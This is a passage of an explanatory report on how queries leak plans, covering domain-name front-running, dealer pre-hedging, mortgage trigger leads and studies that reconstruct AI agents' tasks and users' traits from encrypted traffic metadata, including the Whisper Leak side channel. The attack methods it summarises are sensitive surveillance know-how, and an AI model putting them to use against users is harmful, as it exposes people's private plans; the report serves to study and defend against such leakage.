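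Misuse of such records would be hard to prove. Competitors working on the same problem can often reach the same answer independently, so a competitor's patent application for a magnetic ceramic seal would not show that anyone had read the engineer's searches. The EDGAR studies were possible because the SEC published its logs and the investors' holdings were also on record. An inventor who suspected a database operator would have to obtain the operator's private logs and trace the information to the competitor.

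## Acting on someone else's query before they do

A database operator that learned of the engineer's seal from the patent searches would have to decide whether a related patent was worth the cost of filing, since the seal might never work and the engineer might file first. Anyone hoping to profit from another party's queries has to make a similar decision, which depends as much on the market as on the queries.

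### Orders and queries

The term front-running comes from the stock and commodity markets, where it means a broker trading ahead of a client. Suppose a client tells a broker to buy 500,000 shares at about £10. The broker first buys 10,000 for itself. The client's larger purchase then pushes the price up to £10.20, and the broker sells its shares for a profit of £2,000. The client pays slightly more because the broker has already taken some of the cheapest shares. This is illegal under American and other securities laws, according to the *SSAC Advisory on Domain Name Front Running* (2007). ICANN coordinates the domain name system, and its Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) borrowed the term for people who register a web address that somebody else has just looked up.

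A client's order to a broker specifies which shares to buy or sell and how many. The client has already decided to trade, and the broker controls when the trade happens. A query only suggests an intention. The pump maker's search for change-of-control clauses contains no price or date, and the pump maker can drop the idea without telling anyone. A broker also has legal duties to its client, whereas a website owner reading an access log has usually promised visitors little beyond the privacy policy.

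### When acting on a query pays

Let p be the chance that a query reflects a real plan, G the gain from acting first if it does, and C the cost of acting. Acting on the query pays on average if:

p × G > C

The observer must also act before the asker, because the gain disappears once the asker has bought the shares or filed the patent. C includes the expected loss from wrong guesses, such as when the observer buys shares ahead of a bid that never comes and their price falls.

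The observer therefore needs p to be higher than C divided by G. If acting costs £1,000 and could bring in £10,000, the observer needs to be right more than one time in ten. If acting costs almost nothing, even a very weak signal is worth acting on. The market for domain names was close to this in 2007.

### Domain-name checks

Someone who wants a domain name usually checks first whether it is available. They type it into the website of a registrar, a company that sells domain names, and the registrar checks with the registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as .com. They can also search WHOIS, a public directory of registrations. If they take a day to decide, somebody else may register the name and offer to sell it to them.

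A registration normally cost a few dollars a year, but a registrar could cancel it within five days and pay nothing. Speculators used this rule for domain tasting, in which they registered huge numbers of names, put advertisements on them, and kept only those that attracted enough visitors. A front-runner with access to these refunds could do the same with names that people had just checked.

The possible gain was much larger than the fee. *Understanding domain registration abuses* (Coull, White and colleagues, 2012) found that names connected with popular topics had resold for $1,832 on average, and that obama.net had sold for $15,500. If a registration cost $7 and could not be refunded, a front-runner expecting the average price would profit on average if the chance of a sale, p, was above about 0.4%. With a refund, almost any chance of a sale would be enough. However, the average covers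 only names that sold, so a name that interested one person would probably bring in less.

SSAC published its warning on 20 October 2007. It listed many parties that could see a name check, including the makers of browser add-ons, websites that offer WHOIS searches, registrars, resellers and registries. It also listed domain-name resolvers, because some people test whether a name is free by trying to visit it. One check could reach several registries, since some registrars automatically look up the same name under other endings to suggest alternatives. ICANN's contracts didn't expressly forbid registrars or registries from using or selling this information. The committee had only anecdotes and incomplete complaints, so it asked the public for evidence.

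By 5 January 2008, ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) had received about 170 replies, 120 of which alleged front-running. Committee members checked registration records and hosting histories, visited the websites, and contacted many of the people who had complained. SSAC's *Report on Domain Name Front Running* (2008) sorts the claims by their most likely explanation.

| Explanation | Share of claims |
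|---|---|
| Domain tasting | 37% |
| Somebody else had their own interest in the name | 25% |
| Too little information to investigate | 19% |
| The claimant had failed to renew the name | 10% |
| The name resembled a popular word and carried advertising | 8% |
| Proven front-running | 0% |

The committee found insufficient evidence that companies offering name checks practised front-running to any appreciable extent, but added that its work did not disprove the practice. It counted a claim as proven only if the evidence ruled out every other plausible explanation, and few customers could do that without the registrar's internal records. Cases classed as tasting could also have started with leaked checks, because that category covers what the new owners did with the names, not how they chose them.

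The 0% also leaves out the registrar Network Solutions, which openly reserved names its visitors had searched for. On 8 January 2008, while the committee was finishing its report, the company began holding any available name that somebody checked on its site and didn't buy. For four days, the name could be bought only from Network Solutions, even if the person had planned to use a cheaper registrar. The company described the hold as protection against front-runners. SSAC noted that people disputed whether the hold helped customers, but did not examine it in detail. In February 2008, a customer filed a class action against Network Solutions and ICANN in a federal court in California, alleging that the hold forced people to pay the company's higher prices.

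Whatever the company's motive, the hold met every part of the profit condition. Four days fell within the refund period, so a hold cost almost nothing, and it could win a sale that might have gone to a competitor. Because the company's own software handled the check, the company could reserve the name before the customer had time to go elsewhere.

On 1 July 2008, ICANN introduced charges for registrars that cancelled too many registrations. Coull and colleagues counted about 42 million tasted .com names in the nearly four months before the change and about 6 million in the four months after it. Any front-runner who relied on refunds would have faced the same charges.

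### How coincidence can look like theft

Before the charges, speculators registered so many names that some were bound to be ones other people had recently checked. Coull and colleagues examined 62.6 million .com registrations from March to October 2008 and found that 76% ended within five days. One speculator's software combined the names of cities or diseases with common phrases and registered the results in batches of tens of thousands. A plumber who checked a name combining their city with "repairs" could easily have lost it to such a program, even if nobody had seen the check.

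People also overestimate how original their ideas are. In July 2007, the .com and .net registries received 5.4 billion WHOIS searches and availability checks, or about 2,000 per second, according to ICANN SSAC. They also received about 1.4 billion attempts to register a name, of which 3.3 million succeeded. The committee took these figures as a sign of intense competition. But many of the failed attempts probably came from software repeatedly trying to grab expiring names, so they are weaker evidence of competition for a newly invented name.

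In the complaints, the delay between checking a name and trying to buy it ranged from hours to weeks. A longer delay gives a buyer unaware of the check more time to choose the same name. People who find their name still available have no reason to complain, so the complaints can't show how often checks lead to losses.

A fair test has to compare domain names that somebody checked with similar names that nobody checked. Coull and colleagues ran such a test between December 2009 and February 2010. Their software turned popular Google searches into domain names that a speculator might want. They checked 16,635 available names on the websites of the 19 most popular registrars, using computers in different places so the checks would seem to come from many people. They held back another 43,629 available names for comparison, and gave each registrar different names so they could trace any increase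 in registrations to one company.

Other people registered 23 of the checked names (0.14%) and 50 of those held back (0.11%). No registrar showed a statistically significant increase. The rate for the held-back names also shows roughly how often this happens by coincidence. If 100,000 people each checked a name like these and waited up to two months, about 115 would lose it without anyone having spied on them.

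This was a much better test than an earlier one for ICANN, which used 100 randomly generated names that a front-runner could have recognised as worthless. But the newer test could detect only fairly frequent front-running. Each registrar received fewer than 900 names on average, and somebody else would have registered about one of those by chance, so the test would have missed a registrar that took one checked name in a thousand. Coull and colleagues also found that many registrars had hard-to-trace subsidiaries through which they could have hidden registrations. And the experiment took place more than a year after the new charges were introduced, so it can't show what registrars did when refunds were unlimited.

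### Requests for price quotes

Clients who ask dealers for prices reveal more of their plans than a domain-name buyer does, but less than they would by placing an order. Investors trade many bonds and currencies through dealers, usually banks, instead of on an exchange. A fund that wants a bond asks several dealers for a price and accepts the best offer or none. IOSCO (2024), the international association of securities regulators, explains that a dealer can learn from such a request which security the client wants to trade, whether it wants to buy or sell, how much and how quickly.

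Suppose a fund asks five dealers to sell it £10 million of the rival pump maker's bonds. One wins the trade, and the other four now know that somebody wants these bonds and that a competitor has probably agreed to supply them. If the winner doesn't own enough of the bonds, it has to buy them, and the losing dealers can buy first and push up the price. A dealer that expects this will charge the fund more from the start.

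Asking another dealer therefore increases both competition and leakage. Suppose the best offer, ignoring leakage, is 30p above fair value per £100 of bonds with one dealer, 20p with two, 16p with three and 14p with four. If each losing dealer adds 3p to the winner's costs, and the winner passes this on, the fund pays 30p, 23p, 22p and 23p, so it should ask three. Researchers can look for this cost by comparing what clients pay when they ask different numbers of dealers, or by following the market price after requests that lead to no trade. The first method is difficult because clients have good reason to ask fewer dealers about their largest and most sensitive trades.

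Some dealers trade after a client requests a price but before the client accepts one, a practice called pre-hedging. A dealer who expects to sell £10 million of bonds may buy some in advance in case the price rises. IOSCO accepts that this can spread out the effect on the market and allow the dealer to offer a better price. It also warns that a dealer could use the information to benefit itself at the client's expense, and that the client may never find out.

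Pre-hedging is most disputed when a request goes to several dealers at once. FIA (2025), an association of trading firms, told IOSCO that a dealer competing for such a request can hardly ever be certain enough of winning to justify hedging in advance. The trading firm Jane Street wanted pre-hedging banned in these cases, Global Trading reports in *‘Front-running’ still allowed under IOSCO pre-hedging recommendations, buyside says*. Supporters replied that pre-hedging lets smaller dealers hold the necessary stock and so increases competition, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Summary of IOSCO's Pre-Hedging Final Report*.

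The profit condition explains why both sides can cite the same trade. Suppose the fund is 90% likely to buy the bonds from one of the five dealers, and each dealer is equally likely to win. Each dealer then has only an 18% chance of needing the bonds for the fund, which is a weak reason to hedge. But a dealer that buys in advance and loses the contest can still profit when the winner looks for bonds, so a front-runner cares about the 90% chance that the fund buys from any of the five.

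In its final report of November 2025, IOSCO recommended that dealers disclose their pre-hedging practices and seek clients' consent beforehand (The DESK, *IOSCO sets pre-hedging guard rails, amid calls for ban*). It did not recommend a ban. The legal boundary remains unclear even for very large trades. In 2025, American courts overturned the 2017 conviction of Mark Johnson, a former head of trading at HSBC (Hemstedt, 2025, *IOSCO Publishes Report on Pre-Hedging*). Prosecutors had accused him of trading ahead of a client's currency order.

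Clients also try to mislead dealers. According to The DESK, Commerzbank complained to IOSCO that customers send test requests for amounts they don't intend to trade, or split a large trade into several parts without revealing the total. Test requests lower p for every request, which discourages front-running but also makes dealers more cautious about the prices they offer to clients who do intend to trade.

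### Mortgage credit checks

For years, American credit bureaus legally sold mortgage applicants' contact and credit details to competing lenders and brokers. A lender's request for an applicant's credit report from Equifax, Experian or TransUnion could trigger the sale, so the industry calls this a trigger lead. The bureau didn't need the applicant's consent. Law360's *How Prohibiting Trigger Leads May Affect Mortgage Marketing* (2025) explains that under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the buyer only had to be ready to make a firm offer of credit.

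A mortgage credit check is an unusually strong signal that someone plans to borrow, since few people apply out of curiosity. The competing lender also has time to act, because a house purchase generally takes weeks. Homebuyers could therefore receive dozens of calls and texts within a short period, according to *Mortgage Lending*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US government's audit office. Some were confused about who was calling, and the wide circulation of their details exposed them to misleading offers.

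Unlike the victim of a front-runner, an applicant could benefit from the sale by finding a cheaper loan. GAO found this benefit limited, since federal survey results suggest that at most 3.5% of homebuyers got a loan through such an offer. Leads could still be profitable for lenders at that rate. Suppose the bureaus sold every applicant's details to 12 lenders, who together won 3.5% of the applicants. Each lender would win about one applicant in 340. If each loan earned a lender $5,000, it could spend nearly $15 on each lead and follow-up call without losing money. The original lender lost some customers because it had run a routine credit check on them.

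Congress restricted the trade in the *Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act* (2025), which became law on 5 September 2025 and took effect 180 days later, on 4 March 2026. A bureau may now sell a lead based on a mortgage credit check only to a company that will make a firm offer and meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has documented the consumer's authorisation.
- It made the consumer's current mortgage or collects the payments on it.
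- It is an insured bank or credit union where the consumer has an account.

Meenan (2026), in *Trigger Lead Practical Ban in Effect*, calls this a practical ban, but an applicant's own bank can still buy the lead without asking. The law also covers only residential mortgages, not leads from checks for other loans, such as car finance. By October 2026, GAO considered it too early to judge the effects on homebuyers.

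### The sale of reading patterns

Companies can also buy what marketers call intent data, which are signs of interest drawn from ordinary reading. Providers such as Bombora gather records of visits to many business websites and use network addresses and cookies to identify the readers' employers. They then check whether a company's staff are reading more about a topic than usual. If employees at a factory suddenly start reading about payroll software, a company that sells it can pay to learn this and call the factory first.

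An increase in reading is much weaker evidence than a mortgage application. One employee may have been writing a talk, or the topic may have been in the news. But if a sales call costs £50 and a contract would earn £50,000, the call is worth making even if only one lead in 500 turns into a sale. The harm to the reader is usually small, although a seller who knows a customer is already interested has less reason to offer a discount.

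Intent data usually covers broad topics, so a provider might report that the pump maker was reading about corporate acquisitions without naming the rival. A bank could use this to offer its services. A share trader would need the rival's name and much stronger evidence, because buying the wrong shares costs more than making an unwanted sales call.

### What an agent changes

The evidence from domain names, dealers and mortgages concerns people and companies that weren't using AI agents, so the effect of agents is a prediction from the profit condition. That effect depends first on timing. Suppose a team of analysts takes three weeks to research the pump maker's bid and looks up the merger rules on day 18. If the board decides on day 30, an observer who recognises the plan from that query has 12 days to buy the rival's shares. An agent could make all the same queries on the first day, which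 would give the observer 29 days if the board still met on day 30.

Cheap research could also lead companies to start researching targets earlier. A company that once investigated a rival only when a deal was likely may now have its agent study ten possible targets every month. The first revealing query would then come months or years before any action. But most of this research would never lead to a bid, so each query would be weaker evidence that a bid is coming.

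SSAC advised people to be ready to register a domain name as soon as they check it. An agent with a budget and permission to spend it could do this within a second. That would defeat a speculator who buys yesterday's list of searches, but not a registrar that wants the name for itself, because the registrar sees the check first and can reserve the name before it replies. Network Solutions' hold worked in much this way.

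Making more queries per decision can protect the asker or expose it, depending on how many of them one observer sees. Suppose the pump maker would pay $1,000 for a good domain name for its new seal, and its agent checks 200 candidates before choosing one. A front-runner who saw only one check would have a 0.5% chance of having found the right name, so the name would be worth $5 to them on average. If registration cost $10 with no refund, buying it would lose money on average. If a person checked only two names, each would be worth $500 on average to a front-runner. But an observer who saw all of the agent's queries might notice it search for trademarks that conflict with one of the 200 names an hour later, and guess that it had settled on that name. If canceling a registration were free, that observer could also register all 200 names without having to guess.

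More queries can also reach more observers, much as a fund reveals its plans to every extra dealer it asks. Most of the sites that Jeong and colleagues' agents visited probably belonged to organisations with no way to profit from the visit. A specialist database of corporate loans is different, because some of its other customers may trade the rival's shares or bonds. Checking a second such database may improve the pump maker's estimate of the rival's debts, but it gives another company with such customers an early sign of the bid. If the second database only repeats the first, the pump maker takes that risk without learning anything new.

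## Recovering an agent's task from encrypted traffic

A database operator can read the queries an agent sends it. The pump maker's internet provider usually sees only metadata, but it sees this for every connection the agent makes. Researchers have tested how much of an agent's task an observer could infer from that metadata.

### What encryption leaves visible

Suppose the agent runs in a browser on an office computer and spends 15 seconds researching the rival. The internet provider could record a log like this invented one.

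| Time | Destination | Data received |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The rival's investor website | 640 KB |
| 09:14:03 | A web-analytics company | 3 KB |
| 09:14:07 | A database of company loans | 95 KB |
| 09:14:15 | The competition authority | 210 KB |

The provider can read the site names if the agent hasn't encrypted them. It can also guess from the amount of data whether the agent opened a long document or a short page.

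Encrypting the site names would leave the IP addresses visible. *Domain Name Encryption Is Not Enough* (2021) examines how an observer can recognise a website from these addresses alone. Web pages often load images, advertisements and analytics code from other companies' servers, so opening one page produces a combination of addresses more distinctive than the site's own address. A repeat visit produces fewer connections because the browser reuses files it stored the first time. Browsers could store 86.1% of the files on the sites studied. An agent that starts every task with an empty browser cache would download them all again, which would make its visits easier to recognise.

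### How researchers reconstructed users' requests

Jeong and colleagues first published their experiment in August 2025, and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They list parties that could carry out such an attack, including domain-name resolvers, internet providers, web proxies, company and government firewalls, and the operators of virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay a customer's traffic through their own servers.

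Jeong and colleagues gave their observer several advantages. It sees all the traffic from one task, separate from anything else on the connection, and it can read the site names. The user doesn't use a VPN, encrypted domain-name lookups, or Tor, which relays traffic through several computers to hide its origin. An office's internet provider would first have to separate the agent's visits from those of everyone else in the building. The researchers expect the agent's rapid bursts to make this easy, but they did not test it.

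An observer has no collection of other people's private requests to learn from, so it creates examples by giving requests to a similar agent and recording which sites the agent visits for each. It then gives a language model a few of these pairs of requests and site lists, adds the site list from an unknown request, and prompts the model to write the request that probably produced it. The main setting used OpenAI's GPT-4o with five example pairs.

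One of the five pairs lists a heating and air-conditioning company, a shop that sells air-treatment equipment, and four servers belonging to advertising, monitoring and customer-service companies. The user had asked what makes a dehumidifier good value for money. A reader of the list might guess that the user was interested in the air at home, but would need some luck to guess dehumidifiers.

The requests came from three public collections that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distributes for testing search systems. The collections contain 50, 60 and 53 requests, on subjects such as travel, health and education. The researchers kept 20 from each for testing and used the rest as examples. They also told the agents to visit at least five pages, because an agent that answers from memory leaves almost nothing to observe. A real agent might answer many simple questions from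 memory.

### What a score of 0.77 means

A reconstructed request can reveal what the user wanted even if its wording differs from the original. Jeong and colleagues therefore had a language model break each request into its purpose, the type of source it calls for and its subject. GPT-4 then compared the original with the reconstruction and gave four scores between 0 and 1.

| What GPT-4 compared | Average score in the main setting |
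|---|---|
| Function: what the user wants to do, such as compare, plan or buy | 0.77 |
| Type of source: for example, travel agencies or health databases | 0.735 |
| Meaning: whether the subjects are the same or closely related | 0.52 |
| Specificity: whether one request is much broader than the other | 0.64 |

The instructions to GPT-4 defined 0.8 as "very similar" and 0.5 as "somewhat related". On average, then, the observer got a good idea of the kind of task and a much rougher idea of its subject.

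Jeong and colleagues use an invented example to explain how they judge whether a reconstruction succeeds. A user asks an agent to "Compare Italy and Spain's digital nomad visas", and the observer reconstructs the request as "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" Both requests ask for a comparison and would send an agent to similar government websites, so the pair should score well on function and type of source. But the observer's version leaves out the two countries and the type of visa, which would lower the other two scores.

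A similar reconstruction for the pump maker might be "How do a company's loans affect a takeover?", which would capture the function of the request but omit the rival's name. The observer could probably fill in the name, because its log would also include the rival's website. Requests about a particular company may therefore reveal more than these average scores suggest, provided that the agent visits the company's own site.

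Jeong and colleagues report recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' requests. This figure is an average similarity score, not the share of requests that the observer worked out. The researchers also told GPT-4 to be generous with partial matches. When they asked a language model for a single score of whether an agent would do the same task, the average was only 0.415. On that scale, 0.5 to 0.7 means roughly the same topic with some important differences, and 0.1 to 0.4 means a loose connection.

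Even a poor guess gets some credit under the four-part scoring method. When the observer could see only 2% of the sites, or one or two names out of about 70, the reconstructions still scored 0.345 for function and 0.41 for type of source. The main scores of 0.77 and 0.735 should therefore be judged by their improvement over scores like these, which is smaller than the main scores alone suggest.

The requests had also been public for about a decade, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them during training. That could have made them easier to reconstruct than a company's private questions.

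### Differences between agents

The researchers compared four agents on requests from the same collection. AutoGen, GPT Researcher and Browser-Use are open-source systems that can run on a user's own machine. OpenAI's Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers.

| Agent | Test requests | Function | Type of source | Meaning | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 20 | 0.77 | 0.735 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
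| OpenAI Deep Research | 5 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| AutoGen | 20 | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.40 | 0.495 |
| Browser-Use | 20 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.485 |

GPT Researcher revealed the most, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to the wider range of sites it visits. It contacted an average of 65 to 78 domains per request, depending on the collection. The upper end of the paper's range of 70 to 140 seems to come from AutoGen, which averaged 144 in a separate experiment on personal traits. The AutoGen recordings included advertising and tracking servers, so the two agents' averages aren't directly comparable.

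The recordings also differ in how closely they match what an internet provider would see. GPT Researcher's list of sites came from the agent's own log of the pages it visited, while AutoGen's came from the browser's network activity, including background connections. Jeong and colleagues describe the AutoGen recordings as noisier but more realistic. An observer can remove some of this noise, as the researchers did, by deleting connections to well-known advertising companies and very small transfers. Still, AutoGen's 0.565 for function may be a better guide than 0.77 to what a provider could achieve against a lightweight browsing agent.

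The result for Deep Research is based on five requests, so one unusual reconstruction could have changed it considerably. A user's internet provider sees only a connection to OpenAI, so the result doesn't mean that the provider could carry out the attack. The result is more relevant to a network company that serves OpenAI, if that company could separate one customer's research from everyone else's.

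The choice of requests mattered about as much as the choice of agent. With GPT Researcher, the function score was 0.755 on one of the other two collections of requests and 0.585 on the other. A company that runs a freely downloadable model inside the agent to keep its research private would gain little against this observer. Switching to such a model lowered the function score on the main collection from 0.77 to 0.735, a difference that could easily be chance with 20 requests.

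The observer doesn't need a particularly advanced model either. Qwen 2.5 32B, which anyone can download, reconstructed requests about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.665 for function without any example pairs, and 15 pairs worked no better than five, so most of its success came from prior knowledge of websites. Stronger models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on type of source and meaning, at 0.785 and 0.57, but GPT-5 scored below the older GPT-4o for function.

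Jeong and colleagues contrast the agents' bursts with people's occasional browsing, but they did not record people doing the same tasks. The experiment therefore cannot show that an agent reveals more than a human researcher would.

### How much of the traffic an observer needs

An observer may miss part of a task because a content-delivery network hides which site the agent is visiting, or because some connections take another route. The researchers tested this by removing sites from the GPT Researcher recordings.

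| Share of sites visible | Function | Type of source | Meaning | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.735 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.765 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.70 | 0.515 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.485 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.455 | 0.335 | 0.395 |

Losing more than half of the sites barely changed the scores, which fell sharply only when fewer than about 14 remained. An agent often visits many sites on the same subject, so almost any sample of them reveals the topic. This may not hold for every plan. If the pump maker's agent visited 69 sites about pumps and one about merger rules, an observer who missed that one site would probably conclude that the company was studying its market.

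Adding visit times to the list of sites brought no consistent improvement, so most of the useful information in this experiment came from the site names. Timing could still help an observer separate the agent's traffic from other people's, which the researchers had already done for their observer. Adding full page addresses raised the function score to 0.81, the meaning score to 0.62, and the single score for the whole task from 0.415 to 0.60. An internet provider can't see those addresses, but a company firewall that decrypts its employees' traffic can.

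The researchers also tested decoy requests and other defences, which weakened the attack by 29% on average but did not stop it.

### Inferring personal traits from a week of research

An observer who can link several tasks to the same user can try to build a profile. Jeong and colleagues took fictional American users from a public dataset that lists 32 traits for each, including age, religion, occupation, political views and personality. They chose five traits per user and had GPT-4o write requests that would reveal those traits directly or indirectly, with three to five requests for each of seven sessions. AutoGen carried out the requests. The researchers then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the list of sites and had it infer as many of the 32 traits as it could.

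With seven sessions, Gemini scored above 0.7 on 12 to 14 traits for most users, and on 19 for the easiest user. With three sessions, it usually did so on six to ten. Gemini did best on health insurance (0.98), military service (0.90), employment status (0.88) and the language spoken at home (0.86). It scored between 0.73 and 0.77 on sex, race and religion, among other traits.

Several of the highest scores are less impressive than they look, because most Americans have health insurance, have never served in the armed forces and speak English at home. A model could do well on these traits by giving everyone the most common answer, and a fair test would subtract the score that this earns. The scoring is also lenient for some traits; a guess that misses a user's age by nine years still scores 0.7. GPT-4o wrote the requests to reveal the chosen traits, so a real user's research might reveal less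 about them. Some traits that the requests weren't written to reveal also scored above 0.5, though guessing common answers could explain part of that too.

### Identifying which agent somebody uses

If an AI company runs both the model and the browser, the pump maker's internet provider can't list the websites the agent visits, but it can still measure the encrypted data passing between the pump maker and the AI company. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to identify which of 50 specialised agents a person was using.

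Different tasks produce different patterns of traffic. An agent that draws a picture might send a short description, pause while it creates the image and then send a large file. A web search produces one burst when results arrive and another when the agent summarises them, while ordinary conversation produces a more even flow. Zhang and colleagues divided each recording of traffic into short periods. They counted the packets, the small units in which computers send data, and measured the amount of data in each period, then trained a neural network on the results.

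The network distinguished five types of activity with 94.1% accuracy. It identified the agent correctly 86.7% of the time when all the traffic came from the 50 agents in its training data. It did slightly worse in the more realistic case where the recordings also included agents that were not in its training data. The researchers designed their requests to trigger each agent's special functions, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question produces much the same traffic as any chatbot. Specialised agents would therefore be harder to identify when people ask them casual questions.

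The agents a person uses can suggest their occupation. A programmer is likely to use coding agents, and a medical researcher is likely to use one that searches the scientific literature. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and allowed the software three guesses per person. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. One of the software's guesses was right for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 58.9% of 5,538 users across all the occupations in the study.

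The researchers also tested the method on 49 real people, and it was right 69.1% of the time. This test relied on the participants' preferences among agents, so it is better evidence of a link between agents and occupations than of what an eavesdropper could learn from their traffic.

An agent's name reveals less about a plan than a list of websites does. But if a director at the pump maker who had used only a general assistant started using an agent built for merger lawyers, the internet provider would have a strong hint about the plan's subject, even without seeing which websites the agent visited.

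### Topics revealed by streamed replies

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending the text a few words at a time as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each packet still roughly follows the length of the text inside. According to Jeong and colleagues, earlier studies showed that the timing of replies and the lengths of these pieces can reveal the general topic of a request.

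In November 2025, security researchers at Microsoft described one such attack, called Whisper Leak. They recorded the encrypted replies of 28 language models to questions about the legality of money laundering and to thousands of unrelated questions. They trained software to tell the two sets of replies apart by packet size and timing. The software did this almost perfectly for many of the models.

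Very few conversations concern any particular topic, which makes them harder for an observer to pick out. The Microsoft researchers therefore estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 was about money laundering. For many models, they projected that the software could still find at least one in twenty of these conversations without raising any false alarms. An internet provider could use the same approach to find companies considering takeovers, but it would have to choose the topic and train the software beforehand, and it would not recover the questions themselves.

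Microsoft told the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, so that packet size no longer closely follows the length of the words. Microsoft did the same in its Azure cloud service, Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also introduced a defence. The Microsoft researchers found that the added text made the attack much less effective, though it does not hide when the pieces arrive or how long the exchange lasts.

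## Whether agents' queries reveal more than human searches

If the pump maker's finance director researched the bid by hand, the search service would still see searches about the rival's debts, its loan clauses and the merger rules. Researchers can assess whether an agent reveals more than the director would by comparing how many queries each sends per task, how long the queries are, how closely each query follows from earlier results, how regular the behaviour is, and how many people's tasks share one stream. An observer generally learns more when there are more queries and they are more detailed, and less when many people's tasks are mixed together.

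### A log of 14 million agent searches

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym between June and December 2025. DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research on agents, searches two fixed collections of English web pages instead of the live web. Its log records each query, the time and the number of results requested, but not the user's original request or which model the agent used.

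The requests came from only 558 network addresses, and many tasks could run from one address at once. To separate the tasks, the researchers trained a classifier to judge whether two queries belonged to the same research task. They added each query to the best-matching open session from the same address. If no session matched, or more than ten minutes had passed, they started a new one. This produced 3.97 million sessions, averaging at most 3.6 queries each.

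Forty-eight percent of the sessions contained a single query, and 90% of the rest contained two to ten. Agents also worked quickly. Within a session, 56% of the gaps between queries lasted ten seconds or less, and 89% lasted under a minute.

A language model then sorted about 113,000 of the sessions with two to ten queries by type of task.

| Type of task | Share of sessions | Average queries per session | Average words per query | Median duration |
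|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 88.6% | 4.0 | 7.6 | 40 seconds |
| Learning how to do something | 4.0% | 3.8 | 10.6 | 26 seconds |
| Comparing, planning or analysing | 7.4% | 4.0 | 12.7 | 31 seconds |

Much of the pump maker's research would fall into the last group, which has the longest queries. A director might type "change of control loans", whereas an agent might ask whether a change-of-control clause lets lenders demand repayment after a takeover by a competitor. An observer can learn much of the plan from the agent's query alone.

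Ning and colleagues cite earlier studies of human search logs, in which people averaged 1.7 queries per session and 77.6% of sessions had only one query. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts the typical human query at two to four words and finds that chatbots' queries are substantially longer. Taken at face value, these figures mean that agents send about twice as many queries per session as people do, and that each query is at least twice as long.

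But the two sets of figures describe different activities. The human logs cover ordinary web use, in which many people type a company's name just to reach its website, and one of the studies dates from 1999. Researchers usually end a human session after a 30-minute gap, while the stricter rule for agents splits their work into more sessions. This could make the number of queries per task look too low.

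The agents' requests may not represent ordinary users either. Each address sent an average of about 26,000 requests, so much of the traffic could have come from developers testing or training their agents. Ning and colleagues found that fewer than 0.4% of a million logged queries closely resembled questions from four well-known tests of agents. That rules out heavy use of those four tests, but not of others.

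### How new search terms reveal what was useful

A search company normally learns from a person's clicks which results they found useful. An agent's software receives the results directly, so there may be no clicks to record, but the agent's next query can provide similar information.

Suppose a search for the rival's debts returns ten pages, and one of them mentions a loan from Northfield Bank. If the agent then searches for "Northfield Bank loan change of control", the search service can guess which page the agent used and which fact in it mattered. An observer who sees only the queries could rerun the first query and look for the bank's name in the results.

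The log Ning and colleagues studied didn't include search results, so they sent the logged queries to DeepResearchGym again. They then checked whether each new word in a query appeared in the results of earlier queries from the same session. On average, 54% of the new words did, and 49% appeared in the results of the query immediately before.

The share of a query's new words that had appeared in earlier results depended on how the agent changed the query. It was 78% when the agent narrowed its search and 70% when it moved to a related subject. It was only 21% when the agent nearly repeated its previous query, partly because the researchers scored any query with no new words as zero. That scoring also lowers the overall average.

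Coincidental matches, on the other hand, inflate the 54%. Almost any page about a company's finances contains the word "debt", so an agent that adds this word to a query may not have taken it from the results. The researchers accept that a match doesn't prove that the agent used the page. An unusual name such as Northfield Bank is much better evidence than a common word, but both count equally toward the 54%.

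*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* supports the general pattern. New words in the chatbots' searches came mostly from the conversation and earlier results, and the share from earlier results grew as the search continued. Queries also became more specific, so later ones probably reveal more about what the user wants.

A search service may learn less from an agent than from a person about which results were useful. A person's click directly identifies the page they chose, while the service has to infer an agent's choice from its next query.

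### How agents and people rephrase their queries

In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded the searches of three small, freely available agents as they answered about 205,000 questions from three public collections. They compared how the agents changed their queries with how people changed theirs, using figures for people from a 2006 study by Pass, Chowdhury and Torgeson.

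After one query, people most often started on something new, asked for more of the same results or substantially changed their wording. The agents more often stopped, changed their wording or went back to a query they had already tried. Part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, since each agent had only one question and couldn't move on to another. But agents in actual use also tend to work on one request at a time, while a person may check the rival's debts, order lunch and then read about merger rules. An observer therefore has fewer unrelated queries to discard when watching an agent.

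Queries that an agent sent for the same question also resembled each other. On average, they had between 35% and 83% of all the words they used in common, depending on the collection. This overlap would help an observer recognise that they belonged to one task.

The same experiment suggests that agents don't always use more words than people. One collection of questions came from real searches on Microsoft's Bing, which averaged 6.4 words, and the agents' searches for those questions averaged 6.2 to 7.0 words. In a collection of more complicated questions, the agents' searches were 8 to 14 words long, compared with nearly 16 for the questions themselves. Agents may therefore look wordy in other comparisons partly because people type short phrases into a search box but write full questions to a chatbot.

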